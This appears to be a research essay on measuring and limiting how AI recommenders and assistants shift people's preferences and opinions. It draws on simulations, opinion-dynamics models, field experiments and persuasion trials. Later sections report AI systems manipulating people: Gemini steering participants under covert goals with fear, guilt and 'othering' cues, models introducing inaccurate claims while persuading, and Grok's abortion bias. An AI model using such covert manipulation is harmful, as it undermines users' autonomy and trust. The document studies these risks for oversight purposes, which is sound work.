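| Recommender | Value to present self (engagement) | Value to initial self | Value to self under random recommender | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
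| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement and the lowest sum. Users ended up enjoying items they would have been indifferent to at the start. With the penalty, the sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05 and users stayed much closer to the safe paths.

Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this slight, but few companies that depend on advertising would accept it voluntarily. The loss is only about 8% compared with the one-step recommender without a penalty, so it may be easier to persuade a company that has not yet adopted long-horizon training to use the method.

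### The forecast was worst for the most harmful recommender

A company that trained an untested recommender on real users would expose them to the influence it wants to avoid, so it would have to train and evaluate the recommender on the learned model of users. Carroll and colleagues also tried this, and because their users were simulated, they could compare the model's estimates with the true values.

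| Recommender (long horizon) | Sum estimated by the learned model | True sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the users, no penalty | 8.91 | 6.33 | +2.58 |
| Trained on the users, with penalty | 14.87 | 16.05 | −1.18 |
| Trained on the learned model, no penalty | 7.17 | 3.36 | +3.81 |
| Trained on the learned model, with penalty | 15.15 | 15.52 | −0.37 |

The learned model correctly ranked both penalised recommenders above both unpenalised ones. It put the two penalised ones in the wrong order, but their true scores are close.

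But a verifier needs accurate scores, not just a correct ranking. Suppose a rule requires a sum of at least 5. The unpenalised recommender trained on the learned model would pass with an estimated sum of 7.17, although its true sum is 3.36. Testing the model on a gentler recommender would not have revealed the problem, because the model's error there was only 0.37.

Most of the 3.81 error comes from the estimated value to the self each user would have been under a random recommender. The model put it at 1.48, but the true value was −1.83, so it got the sign wrong. The other two estimates were closer. The model estimated engagement at 6.49 against a true value of 6.40, and the value to the initial self at −0.80 against −1.24. After a launch, a company can compare the engagement forecast with clicks and viewing time, but it can't check the estimate with the largest error, because it can't observe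 what the same users would have wanted under a random recommender.

Carroll and colleagues also found in a separate test that their network was less accurate at predicting this alternative history than at its other tasks. One reason they give is that it has to predict preferences under a recommender different from the one that produced the data. Yet the simulated data were unusually helpful, because in half of the histories the recommender showed an even mix of all content 80% of the time, as the random recommender does. A commercial platform's records would contain much less data of this kind.

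More encouragingly, the learned model slightly underestimated the score of the penalised recommender trained on it, even though the recommender could have raised its estimated score by exploiting the model's mistakes. However, the recommender could choose among only six types of slate, so it had few ways to exploit such mistakes.

### Assumptions about choices and about randomness

The choice model is the only part of the method written by hand, and choices alone can't confirm it, just as purchases could not reveal the saver's responsiveness. A user with β = 1 who values a jazz video at 1 picks it as often as a user with β = 4 who values it at 0.25. This caused little trouble in the researchers' simulation, where they had given the network a suitable form for preferences in advance.

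They also ran the method with wrong values of β. Its estimates stayed close to the best possible ones, and larger errors in β made its predictions of choices worse, so a company could use bad predictions as a warning sign. This check cannot distinguish between two choice models that predict the same choices. The form of the choice model matters too. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which replacing the usual formula with a model of less rational choice significantly changed a simulation's predictions about diversity.

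Platforms can test a choice model on real people. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment in which Netflix divided users into eight groups of about a million and, for five weeks, showed each group more titles of one kind, such as films. The researchers used it to check whether their model captured how recommendations affect viewing. This is a much stronger test than fitting old records, but it only covers what people watch when the feed changes, which can change even if their tastes don't.

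Logs of past behavior are also limited because the previous recommender decided what users could choose. *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026) gives the example of a user who loves jazz but only gets pop recommendations. The log contains no sign that the user likes jazz, so a model trained on it can't learn this.

Carroll's simulated users also had to pick something from every slate. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users who can cut back instead. In that model, a user who always clicks drifts away from their original opinion, while one who gradually uses the platform less drifts back to it. A forecast that leaves out this option may exaggerate the shift for people who would have cut back. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding a "pick nothing" option to every slate.

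The random recommender is also a questionable baseline, because a random feed reflects whatever the catalogue contains. In the simulation the catalogue covered all tastes evenly, but if three-quarters of a platform's uploads were designed to provoke outrage, three-quarters of a random feed would be too, and a drift towards outrage would count as safe. A random feed differs from a personalised one in other ways too. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a large experiment in which a platform replaced some users' preference profiles with random ones, and these users saw posts that were less popular than those the control group saw.

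When preferences are hidden, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the actions people would take in one fixed situation under the new recommender and under the baseline. For example, a company could show two groups the same ten videos and compare what they pick. This comparison doesn't need a choice model because it assumes nothing about the values behind the choices, but it covers only that situation.

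### What experiments on real feeds have found

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Field experiments have since measured shifts in political attitudes, and their results make it harder to choose a baseline.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the other way had no significant effect on these views.

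The algorithm probably led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. The two groups had chosen different feeds before the study, so they may also differ in ways the researchers could not measure. Still, a company that tests its recommender by switching it off for some existing users could find no difference and wrongly conclude that the recommender had never changed anyone. The 2022 method addresses this problem in principle by working backward to estimate users' initial preferences. But the company would then depend on the model's estimate of what would have happened from the start, which was the least accurate part of the method in simulation.

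Changing the order of posts can also shift attitudes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The researchers used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved them up or down the feed. According to Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, people who saw more of these posts felt about 2 points cooler towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw fewer felt about 2 points warmer. A limit on distance from the ordinary feed would treat these two shifts as equally bad.

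In a longer test, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried five alternative rankings that favoured content such as constructive posts or reliable news. The test ran for six months on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people. Across all five rankings, the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

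These small changes in use suggest that a less divisive feed need not reduce engagement by as much as the 30% in Carroll's simulation. The comparison is rough, because the researchers designed the rankings to change attitudes in a direction they favoured and did not train them to keep preferences on a reference path. The experiment also covered only desktop use and could not measure effects that spread between users.

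A forecast of a recommender's influence is most useful if someone also tests it on people. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes close to this. The researchers used one experiment to estimate how people respond to rankings, simulated the feedback loop, and then ran a second experiment. Personalised rankings that rewarded engagement increased polarisation and the consumption of extreme content, as an earlier theory had predicted. This confirmed the direction of the effect in a controlled setting, which is much easier than predicting its size on a working platform.

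### A reminder to go to sleep

Recommenders keep learning after launch, so their influence can change in ways that a forecast that treats the recommender as fixed would miss. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed a 2022 experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For one week, the platform made these videos more likely to appear between 1 and 5 a.m. in the feeds of a randomly chosen 10% of users. Each user received at most one boosted video, while a typical feed has about 400 videos a day.

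The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. In a sample of 200,000 users, those eligible for the boost used the app 14.75% more late at night and 2.18% more overall than the control group. Their late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues attribute this mainly to the recommender. People's responses to the celebrity videos apparently revealed interests that the recommender had underestimated, so it changed their feeds. In the following weeks, games made up a larger share of recommendations and books a smaller one. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment.

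In almost every category, people also became more likely to watch the videos the platform showed them. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had become better at choosing videos within each category, but they can't fully rule out that the campaign strengthened people's attachment to the platform. They did not measure whether users were better or worse off.

Any penalty on induced preference shifts needs to distinguish a change in taste from a better match to existing tastes. Carroll's method estimates preferences from what people choose given what they were shown, so showing someone more games would not by itself raise the estimate of their taste for games. But if the model describes videos only by category, a better choice of game videos looks the same as a stronger taste for games, and the penalty could punish a recommender for serving existing tastes well. The model could also wrongly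 attribute a real change in taste to better matching.

### What platforms have measured

There is no public record of a platform penalising its recommender for shifting users' preferences, though some platforms have measured effects on attitudes. In the best-known case, described by Gauthier and colleagues, academics worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to replace the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. They detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. The study tested switching an algorithm off for people who already used it, so it has the same limitation as the second half of the experiment on X.

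Platforms routinely measure what people consume. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes a Netflix experiment on 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days in 2025. The control group kept the old version of the recommender while the others received every improvement to personalisation, so Netflix could measure their combined effect. Such a control group is already a reference path, though one that includes the old recommender's influence. If a platform also asked both groups about their preferences, or gave them the same fixed set of choices, it could measure the shift in preferences that its updates caused and compare it with a forecast made before launch.

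## How can many small influences on a whole population be specified?

Limiting how far a system may shift each user's preferences does not limit how far it may shift a society. Small changes add up over many conversations, and people pass them on to others who have never used the system. A rule about the total effect therefore needs a model of how people influence one another. Verifiers can already compute with the simpler models of this kind. But different models predict very different long-run effects from a small, steady influence, and there is little evidence that they describe large populations accurately.

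### Why a limit per conversation is not enough

Suppose support for a policy runs from 0 to 1, the average citizen is at 0.4, and an AI assistant leans towards 0.9. The developer promises that no conversation will move anyone by more than 0.01. Each conversation moves the user 1% of the way towards the assistant's position. For the average citizen, that is 0.005 at first and less later, so the developer keeps the promise. But the promise doesn't limit the total shift over a hundred conversations.

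The developer could limit each user's running total instead. That would address cumulative effects on one person, like those on the saver who went from 0.889 one day to 0.985 the next. It would not address collective effects, because someone who has never used the assistant may pick up its view from a colleague who has. Collective effects also distort tests that compare users with non-users in the same town. If the non-users' views have shifted too, the comparison understates the assistant's influence.

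### What three models predict

Opinion models usually represent each person's view as a number that changes in steps. In the DeGroot model, people repeatedly adopt a weighted average of the opinions around them:

x_i(t+1) = sum over j of w_ij × x_j(t)

Here x_i(t) is person i's opinion at step t, and w_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j. Each person's weights add up to 1. Without outside influence, a population in which everyone is linked to everyone else, directly or through other people, normally converges on a single opinion.

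An AI that speaks to everybody and always takes the same position is one more voice in each average. If its weight is a, each step closes a fraction a of the remaining distance, so after t steps the population has moved

1 − (1 − a)^t

of the way. With a weight of 1%, that is 63% after 100 steps and 99% after 459. The population eventually moves the whole way however small the weight is, and a weight of 0.01% only makes it take about 100 times as long. People who never hear the AI end up at its position too, provided that they are linked to people who do.

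The Friedkin-Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, adds a pull towards each person's original opinion:

x_i(t+1) = λ_i × x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) × sum over j of w_ij × x_j(t)

The number λ_i (lambda) is person i's stubbornness. If it is 0 for everybody, this is the DeGroot model. If everyone has the same λ and is equally influential, and the AI has weight a in each social average, the population's average settles at

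(1 − λ) × a / (λ + (1 − λ) × a)

of the way to the AI's position. With λ at 10% and a at 1%, that is 0.009 / 0.109, or about 8%.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for an AI that edits people's posts but has no posts of its own. If each edit pulls a post 1% of the way towards the position the AI treats as neutral, the population ends up 8.3% of the way there, so the network amplifies the effect of one edit about eight times. In this model, amplification occurs whenever λ is below roughly one half.

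Suppose a collective rule allows the average opinion to shift by at most 0.1, which is 20% of the way from 0.4 to 0.9. The assistant meets the rule if and only if λ is at least 0.038.

| Stubbornness, λ | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DeGroot) | 9.6% | 63.4% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 60.8% | 90.9% |
| 0.01 | 9.1% | 43.1% | 49.7% |
| 0.1 | 5.7% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

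A short experiment can't measure λ precisely enough to show how far opinion will eventually move. After ten steps, populations with λ at 0 and at 0.01 differ by only 0.0025 on the opinion scale, although one will eventually move twice as far as the other. The view people are pulled back to may not be stable either. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) notes that it may come from the media and not from their own starting opinion. If people grow up with the AI and it helps to form that view, their stubbornness adds to its influence.

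Bounded-confidence models assume that people ignore opinions too far from their own. In the Hegselmann-Krause version, each person moves to the plain average of all opinions within a distance ε (epsilon) of theirs, their own included:

x_i(t+1) = average of x_j(t) over every j with |x_j(t) − x_i(t)| ≤ ε

According to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a population splits into separate clusters if ε is below a critical value. Suppose Ann is at 0.5, Ben at 0.7 and the AI at 0.9. A small difference in ε then determines whether the AI has no effect or brings both people to its opinion. If ε is 0.18, they are all more than ε apart, so nobody influences anyone. If ε is 0.22, Ann and the AI both influence Ben, while only Ben influences Ann. Ann moves to 0.6, 0.65 and then 0.69, which is close enough for the AI to influence her too, and she and Ben both end up at 0.9.

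All three calculations keep the AI's position fixed, but developers retrain AI systems on what people write. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) treats an AI as a stubborn outside agent whose position follows its users' past views. In the DeGroot example, if the AI also moved 1% of the way towards the population at each step, the population would shift by 50% of the initial distance between them instead of 100%.

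### What a verifier could check

A collective specification needs a reference path for the population. In these models, the obvious choice is the same population with the AI's weight set to 0. One version of the rule might have three limits:

- The average opinion stays within 0.1 of the reference path.
- The variance, which measures how spread out opinions are, stays within 0.02 of its value on the reference path.
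- No more than 5% of people end up on the other side of 0.6 from where they would have been.

The table applies these limits to four invented populations.

| Reference path | With the AI | Shift in average | Change in variance | Crossed 0.6 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 0.5 | Everyone at 0.58 | 0.08 | 0 | 0% | Allowed |
| Everyone at 0.5 | Half at 0.3, half at 0.7 | 0 | +0.04 | 50% | Violation |
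| Half at 0.2, half at 0.8 | Everyone at 0.5 | 0 | −0.09 | 50% | Violation |
| Everyone at 0.5 | 97% at 0.5, 3% at 1 | 0.015 | +0.007 | 3% | Allowed |

The limit on the average misses both polarisation and a loss of diversity, so the limit on variance has to cover decreases as well as increases. The last row passes even though three people in a hundred have become extremists. A serious specification would need a second, much stricter threshold near the ends of the scale.

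For the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a verifier can bound the shift without knowing who talks to whom. The general formula of Tsirtsis and colleagues implies that nobody's final opinion can shift by more than the fraction given above, calculated with the smallest λ in the population and the largest a. If everyone's λ is at least 0.1 and the AI's weight is at most 1%, no one ends up more than 0.083 from their reference path on a scale of 0 to 1. A regulator could read and dispute this bound, because it depends on only two numbers. But a single person with λ = 0 raises the bound to 1, so easily influenced people are again a problem for verification.

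*Unified Opinion Dynamic Modeling as Concurrent Set Relations in Rewriting Logic* (Olarte, Ramírez and colleagues, 2024) expresses the standard models in a formal language. A general verification tool can then search the states that a population can reach, or estimate the probability of an outcome such as consensus within a given number of steps. The same tool could estimate the probability that an assistant breaks the limits above.

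The parameters still have to be determined, and Xing, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) work on that problem in *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations*. Their method takes a record of whose opinion was above or below a threshold at each step and checks whether a Friedkin-Johnsen model with given parameters could have produced it. It replaces the infinitely many possible parameters with a finite grid and uses an automatic solver to do the check. Under stated assumptions about the network and how many people are near the threshold, a clear enough failure on the grid also rules out all the nearby models. A verifier could then require the assistant to pass for every set of parameters that the record doesn't rule out.

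The record may be consistent with too many sets of parameters. In a simulation of ten people over nine steps, several sets produced identical records. In the policy example, if everyone starts at 0.4 and a poll records only whether people are above 0.5, it detects no change for the first 22 steps, whether λ is 0 or 0.1. At step 23 the whole DeGroot population (λ = 0) crosses 0.5, but the stubborn population (λ = 0.1) never does.

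Control engineers have tried to build the limits into the recommender itself. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, design one that earns a reward for engagement and pays penalties for polarisation, for overexposing users and for moving opinions away from where they would have settled without recommendations. They prove that the system settles into a single stable state if

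deviation penalty + polarisation penalty > (engagement reward)² / (4 × exposure penalty)

With deviation and polarisation penalties of 0.5 each and an exposure penalty of 1, the engagement reward must be below 2. If it is too high, opinions in the model can grow without bound, or there may be no best recommendation. Other designs carry this risk too. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (2024) gives a numerical example in which maximising engagement on a Friedkin-Johnsen network causes drastic shifts in opinion.

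Stability is not enough to meet the specification, because a population can settle in a stable state far from its reference path. A later paper, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), designs the controller so that opinions converge to the optimal steady state. That state still balances engagement against the penalties, so a company that wanted a fixed limit would have to check separately that the state met it.

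### Can users protect themselves?

A limit on the platform might matter less if people noticed their views drifting and cut back. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, extend the earlier model of users who cut back to a social network. When a user clicks on a recommendation u, their next opinion is

α × original opinion + β × neighbours' average + (1 − α − β) × u

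When a user doesn't click, the recommendation drops out and the other two weights grow in proportion. A reactive user clicks often at first, but becomes less likely to click each time their opinion is further from the original than they can tolerate. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if there is one reactive user among people who click on everything, and constant clicking would push that user past their tolerance, the user's probability of clicking falls to zero in the long run.

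Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, everyone starts at 0, and the platform always recommends content at 1. People who click on everything settle at 0.286. With no neighbours, the reactive user would return to 0. With neighbours at 0.286, the reactive user settles at 0.107, more than a third of the neighbours' drift, despite no longer clicking on anything. A user who opts out also loses whatever was useful or entertaining in the recommendations. So a rule that only guarantees each person the freedom to leave does not protect them from the platform's effect on everybody else.

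### How well the models fit real people

The Friedkin-Johnsen model has the best experimental record of the three, but only in small and medium-sized groups. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) describes the classic experiment, in which 30 groups of four people discussed 15 dilemmas about risk. Participants stated how confident they would need to be before choosing a risky option with a high payoff. They also distributed chips to show how much weight they had given to themselves and to each of the others. Researchers could not collect such reports from every user of a chatbot.

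Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of small groups in *DEBATE*. Excluding incomplete or invalid sessions, their data covered 2,788 US residents in 697 groups of four, who discussed topics such as euthanasia and astrology in three rounds of posts and private chats. The table shows how much the spread of opinions within a group, measured as a standard deviation on a six-point scale, changed in groups held out of the fitting.

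| | Public posts | Private opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B playing the participants | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| The same model after training on human discussions | −0.11 | −0.06 |

For public posts, a fitted DeGroot model predicted a change of −0.37, more than four times the real one. But Chuang and colleagues report that it did well on average error in predicting each group's convergence, so the evidence against it is mixed. Predicting too much convergence would be a serious fault in a verifier. If the model predicts that people will come to agree anyway, the reference path has little diversity, and an AI that makes everybody think alike stays within the limit on variance.

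Using language models as participants does not remove the need for a theory of influence. The untrained model agreed too quickly because it responded too strongly to the other speaker's opinion. Training on human discussions corrected most of this, though in private the trained model then converged slightly too little. Researchers have also fitted the classical formulas to groups of AI agents. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) warns that fitting the influence weights mixes up the agents' behavior with the effects of their particular network. Such a fit may not transfer to another network.

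The results for whole populations are worse. Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, tested the Hegselmann-Krause model and three others, one of them derived from experiments on people. They used the European Social Survey, which has run every two years or so since 2002, and picked six series in which opinion had changed substantially, including attitudes to immigration in the UK and trust in other people in Hungary. They tuned each model on the earlier surveys and used it to predict the later ones. Their score was

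1 − (model's error / error of predicting no change)

so that a perfect model scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. Scores clustered around 0 for all four models, and none consistently beat the prediction that nothing would change. The tuning had mostly frozen the models, with settings under which hardly anyone influenced anyone else.

The method itself works, because it recovered the dynamics from artificial data generated by three of the four models, even with some noise added. Moor-Smith and Carpentras did not test the DeGroot or Friedkin-Johnsen models. The survey also questions different people each time, and real opinions respond to events such as wars and elections as well as to conversation. Even so, the result is a warning against tuning a model on surveys and then verifying an AI against it. In a frozen Hegselmann-Krause model, ε is close to 0, so the simulated people ignore the AI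 as well as each other, and almost any assistant passes.

Better data of the same kind may not be enough. *Opinion dynamics in social networks* (2022) notes that observational data often cannot establish what causes what, and *Cultural, Structural, and Mediated Routes to Polarization in a Nonlinear Mean-Field Model* (2026) notes that different mechanisms can produce polarised populations that look alike. A developer would need experiments that vary how much whole communities use AI, not just how much individuals do.

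### Shared systems that lean the same way

Many small influences matter most if they all point in the same direction, and there is some evidence that language models' influences do. Tsirtsis and colleagues gave nine models from five families social media posts on contested topics and asked them to improve the writing without changing the meaning. All nine shifted the opinions expressed, and the families' biases were largely similar, possibly because the models were trained on overlapping internet data. In one dataset, Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted posts in favour of every topic except atheism.

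The researchers then simulated opinion on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using the edits they had measured from Gemma. When 60% of users had the model edit their posts, the long-run shift in average opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the average effect of a single edit. The researchers had to assume how stubborn users were, and the shift was larger when they assumed less stubbornness.

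Recommenders may also narrow what people consume. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates the loop in which people's choices train a recommender that influences their next choices, starting from the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. By the end of the simulation, people who followed recommendations more often sometimes had more varied consumption than those who followed them less. But when how often people followed recommendations was held fixed, each person's variety fell over time with every recommender tested. Comparing heavy and light users on a single date could therefore make a recommender appear to broaden consumption while everyone's consumption is narrowing. The simulated users chose by an assumed formula, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment on people.

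### Several systems, each within its limit

In the earlier example, the population is at 0.4, λ is 0.1, and the rule allows average opinion to shift by at most 0.1. One assistant at 0.9 with a weight of 1% shifts it by 0.041. If three companies each launch such an assistant, the combined shift is 0.106, which breaks the rule.

Each company has a good defence. Its assistant alone would cause a shift of 0.041, and withdrawing it while the other two stayed would reduce the shift by only 0.030, both far below 0.1. If the companies launched one after another, the third would break the rule, although its product is no different from the others. It seems arbitrary to blame that company for launching last, but the rule has no effect if nobody is held responsible.

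The effects of assistants that lean in different directions would partly cancel out, so the total also depends on what competitors do. *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics* (Glass and Glass, 2020) uses a bounded-confidence model to simulate two stubborn groups competing for everyone else. Small changes in the parameters could switch the whole population from one group to the other. If real populations behave this way, a company could change the result for millions of people with an adjustment that looks trivial in its own tests.

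European law regulates each company separately. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to public debate and elections, and to give approved researchers access to data. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that this law and the AI Act still leave a severe gap in accountability, because a slight slant in edited posts is probably legal. Neither a company's own risk assessment nor an audit of its product would normally reveal the combined influence of several products.

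Auditors can at least find out who caused a slant. Tsirtsis and colleagues reconstructed the "Explain this post" feature on X from its published instructions and ran it on 78 posts about abortion. The AI model, Grok, supported the position of pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than that of pro-choice posts. They removed the instructions one at a time and traced the bias to a guideline that told the model to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without that guideline, the bias was no longer statistically significant. Auditors can identify the responsible company this way without a model of the public, but the method does not show how much influence the company may have.

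The most direct way is to set a shared budget, like a fishing quota. In the example, the average shifts by at most 0.1 if the assistants' combined weight is at most 2.8%, so three equal companies could have 0.93% each. A regulator would have to measure every assistant's weight, which no single company can do, and reduce each share to 0.69% if a fourth equal company arrived. It would also have to choose a value for λ. If it chose 0.1 and the true value were 0.05, the same budget would allow a shift of 0.17.

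## Can experiments on people take the place of a model?

Every model of people so far has needed numbers that can only be measured in real people, such as the saver's responsiveness or a population's stubbornness. A developer could skip the model and measure a system's effect directly in a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to talk to the AI system or do something else, and the difference between the groups estimates the system's average effect. They don't have to know why people react as they do, and they can observe a reference path in the control group instead of predicting it.

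Trials have produced the best evidence so far on how much AI systems influence people. But their results hold only for the version of the system tested, for people like the volunteers, and for the length of the trial. A developer who applies them more widely is still relying on a model of people, though a very simple one. Even the largest trials are too small to rule out rare, serious harm.

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

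Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India). In each country they ran one study on public policy, one on finance and one on health.

Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read flip cards, and the others chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges. Gemini had a covert goal, such as steering the person towards one of two funds. Under explicit steering, it also had instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. Under non-explicit steering, its instructions left out the techniques and prohibited inventing misinformation or deceiving. The flip cards were also one-sided, so the studies don't compare Gemini with balanced advice.

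Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had two chances to act on it:

- In the policy studies, on topics such as police use of live facial recognition, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3.
- In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a real $1 bonus on their choice.
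- In health, they chose between two food supplements. They could ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

The researchers invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements. The table gives odds ratios, which are the odds of an outcome among people who talked to Gemini divided by the odds among people who read the cards. A ratio of 1 means no difference. A belief counts as strengthened if it moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, and as flipped if it crossed the middle.

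| Outcome (explicit / non-explicit steering) | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed the petition or asked for an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or staked bonus money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Gemini did significantly better than the cards in 13 of these 24 comparisons and significantly worse in one, the 0.73 in health. It significantly affected what people did with their money only in finance, where 62% staked their bonus after explicit steering, compared with 52% after the cards.

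The ratios depend heavily on how persuasive the cards were. After explicit steering, 59% of the people who could strengthen their belief did so in health, and 49% in finance. Yet the odds ratio is 1.04 in health and 4.76 in finance, because the cards alone strengthened the beliefs of 58% in health and 17% in finance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have appealed more because they looked like reviews from a focus group. A developer could therefore make almost any system look harmless by comparing it with a persuasive enough leaflet.

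Results also differed by country. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to act, although their beliefs strengthened less often. These tests pool the people who talked to Gemini with those who read the cards, so they don't establish that Gemini's influence varied between countries. They are still a good reason not to assume that the results of a British trial apply to Indian users.

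### Do manipulative techniques work?

The researchers also used a language model as a judge to count manipulative cues in Gemini's replies. They looked for eight techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, and "othering", which means blaming or disparaging an out-group. They counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had checked the judge only on that subject. Under explicit steering, 30.3% of replies contained at least one cue. Under non-explicit steering, where nobody had asked for manipulative cues, 8.8% did.

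Explicit steering had a significantly larger effect than non-explicit steering in only 3 of 12 comparisons across all three subjects. Among policy participants, about 15% donated under both kinds of steering, and 40% signed the petition under explicit steering, compared with 39% under non-explicit steering. If the cues did the persuading, explicit steering should have worked much better.

The link between cues and effects also varied with the cue. People were less likely to change their belief or act as Gemini urged if it had appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their belief if it had maligned an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. Akbulut and colleagues corrected these results after finding a data-filtering error in the original version.

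The cue-by-cue results are exploratory, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of tests. Gemini chose when to use each cue, so it may have used fear when somebody was already resisting. A trial that assigned cues at random could separate the effect of each cue from the circumstances in which Gemini used it.

The judge is another weak point. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set made up largely of difficult ones. On a small sample of these, its agreement with human experts was 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The experts agreed even less with lay raters. Errors like these tend to hide real associations, so some cues may matter more than the study suggests.

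Under both explicit and non-explicit steering, Gemini's replies contained manipulative cues more than twice as often when a language model played the participant as when the participant was a real person. With simulated participants, 64.5% of replies contained cues under explicit steering, 22.3% under non-explicit steering, and 1.9% when Gemini's only goal was to help the user decide. The researchers think the gap between real and simulated participants is probably due to differences in how they behave. Simulated users can therefore distort tests of what a system says, as well as forecasts of how people react.

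### Changing opinions and changing behaviour

Trials of persuasion in general are larger, but they don't separate manipulation from honest argument. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had language models argue for positions on 707 political issues in experiments with 76,977 British adults. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a control group. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points.

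A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained. Conversations were also more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

Much of the effect seems to have come from information. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told to be as persuasive as they could. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions. However, the instruction to use facts cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% in one version of GPT-4o. Telling a model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims may be a by-product of making more claims.

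A trial that records only opinions can miss what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to persuade people to support one of eight causes, such as nuclear disarmament. Participants counted as having signed a petition only if they entered their name and email address on a real petition website. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

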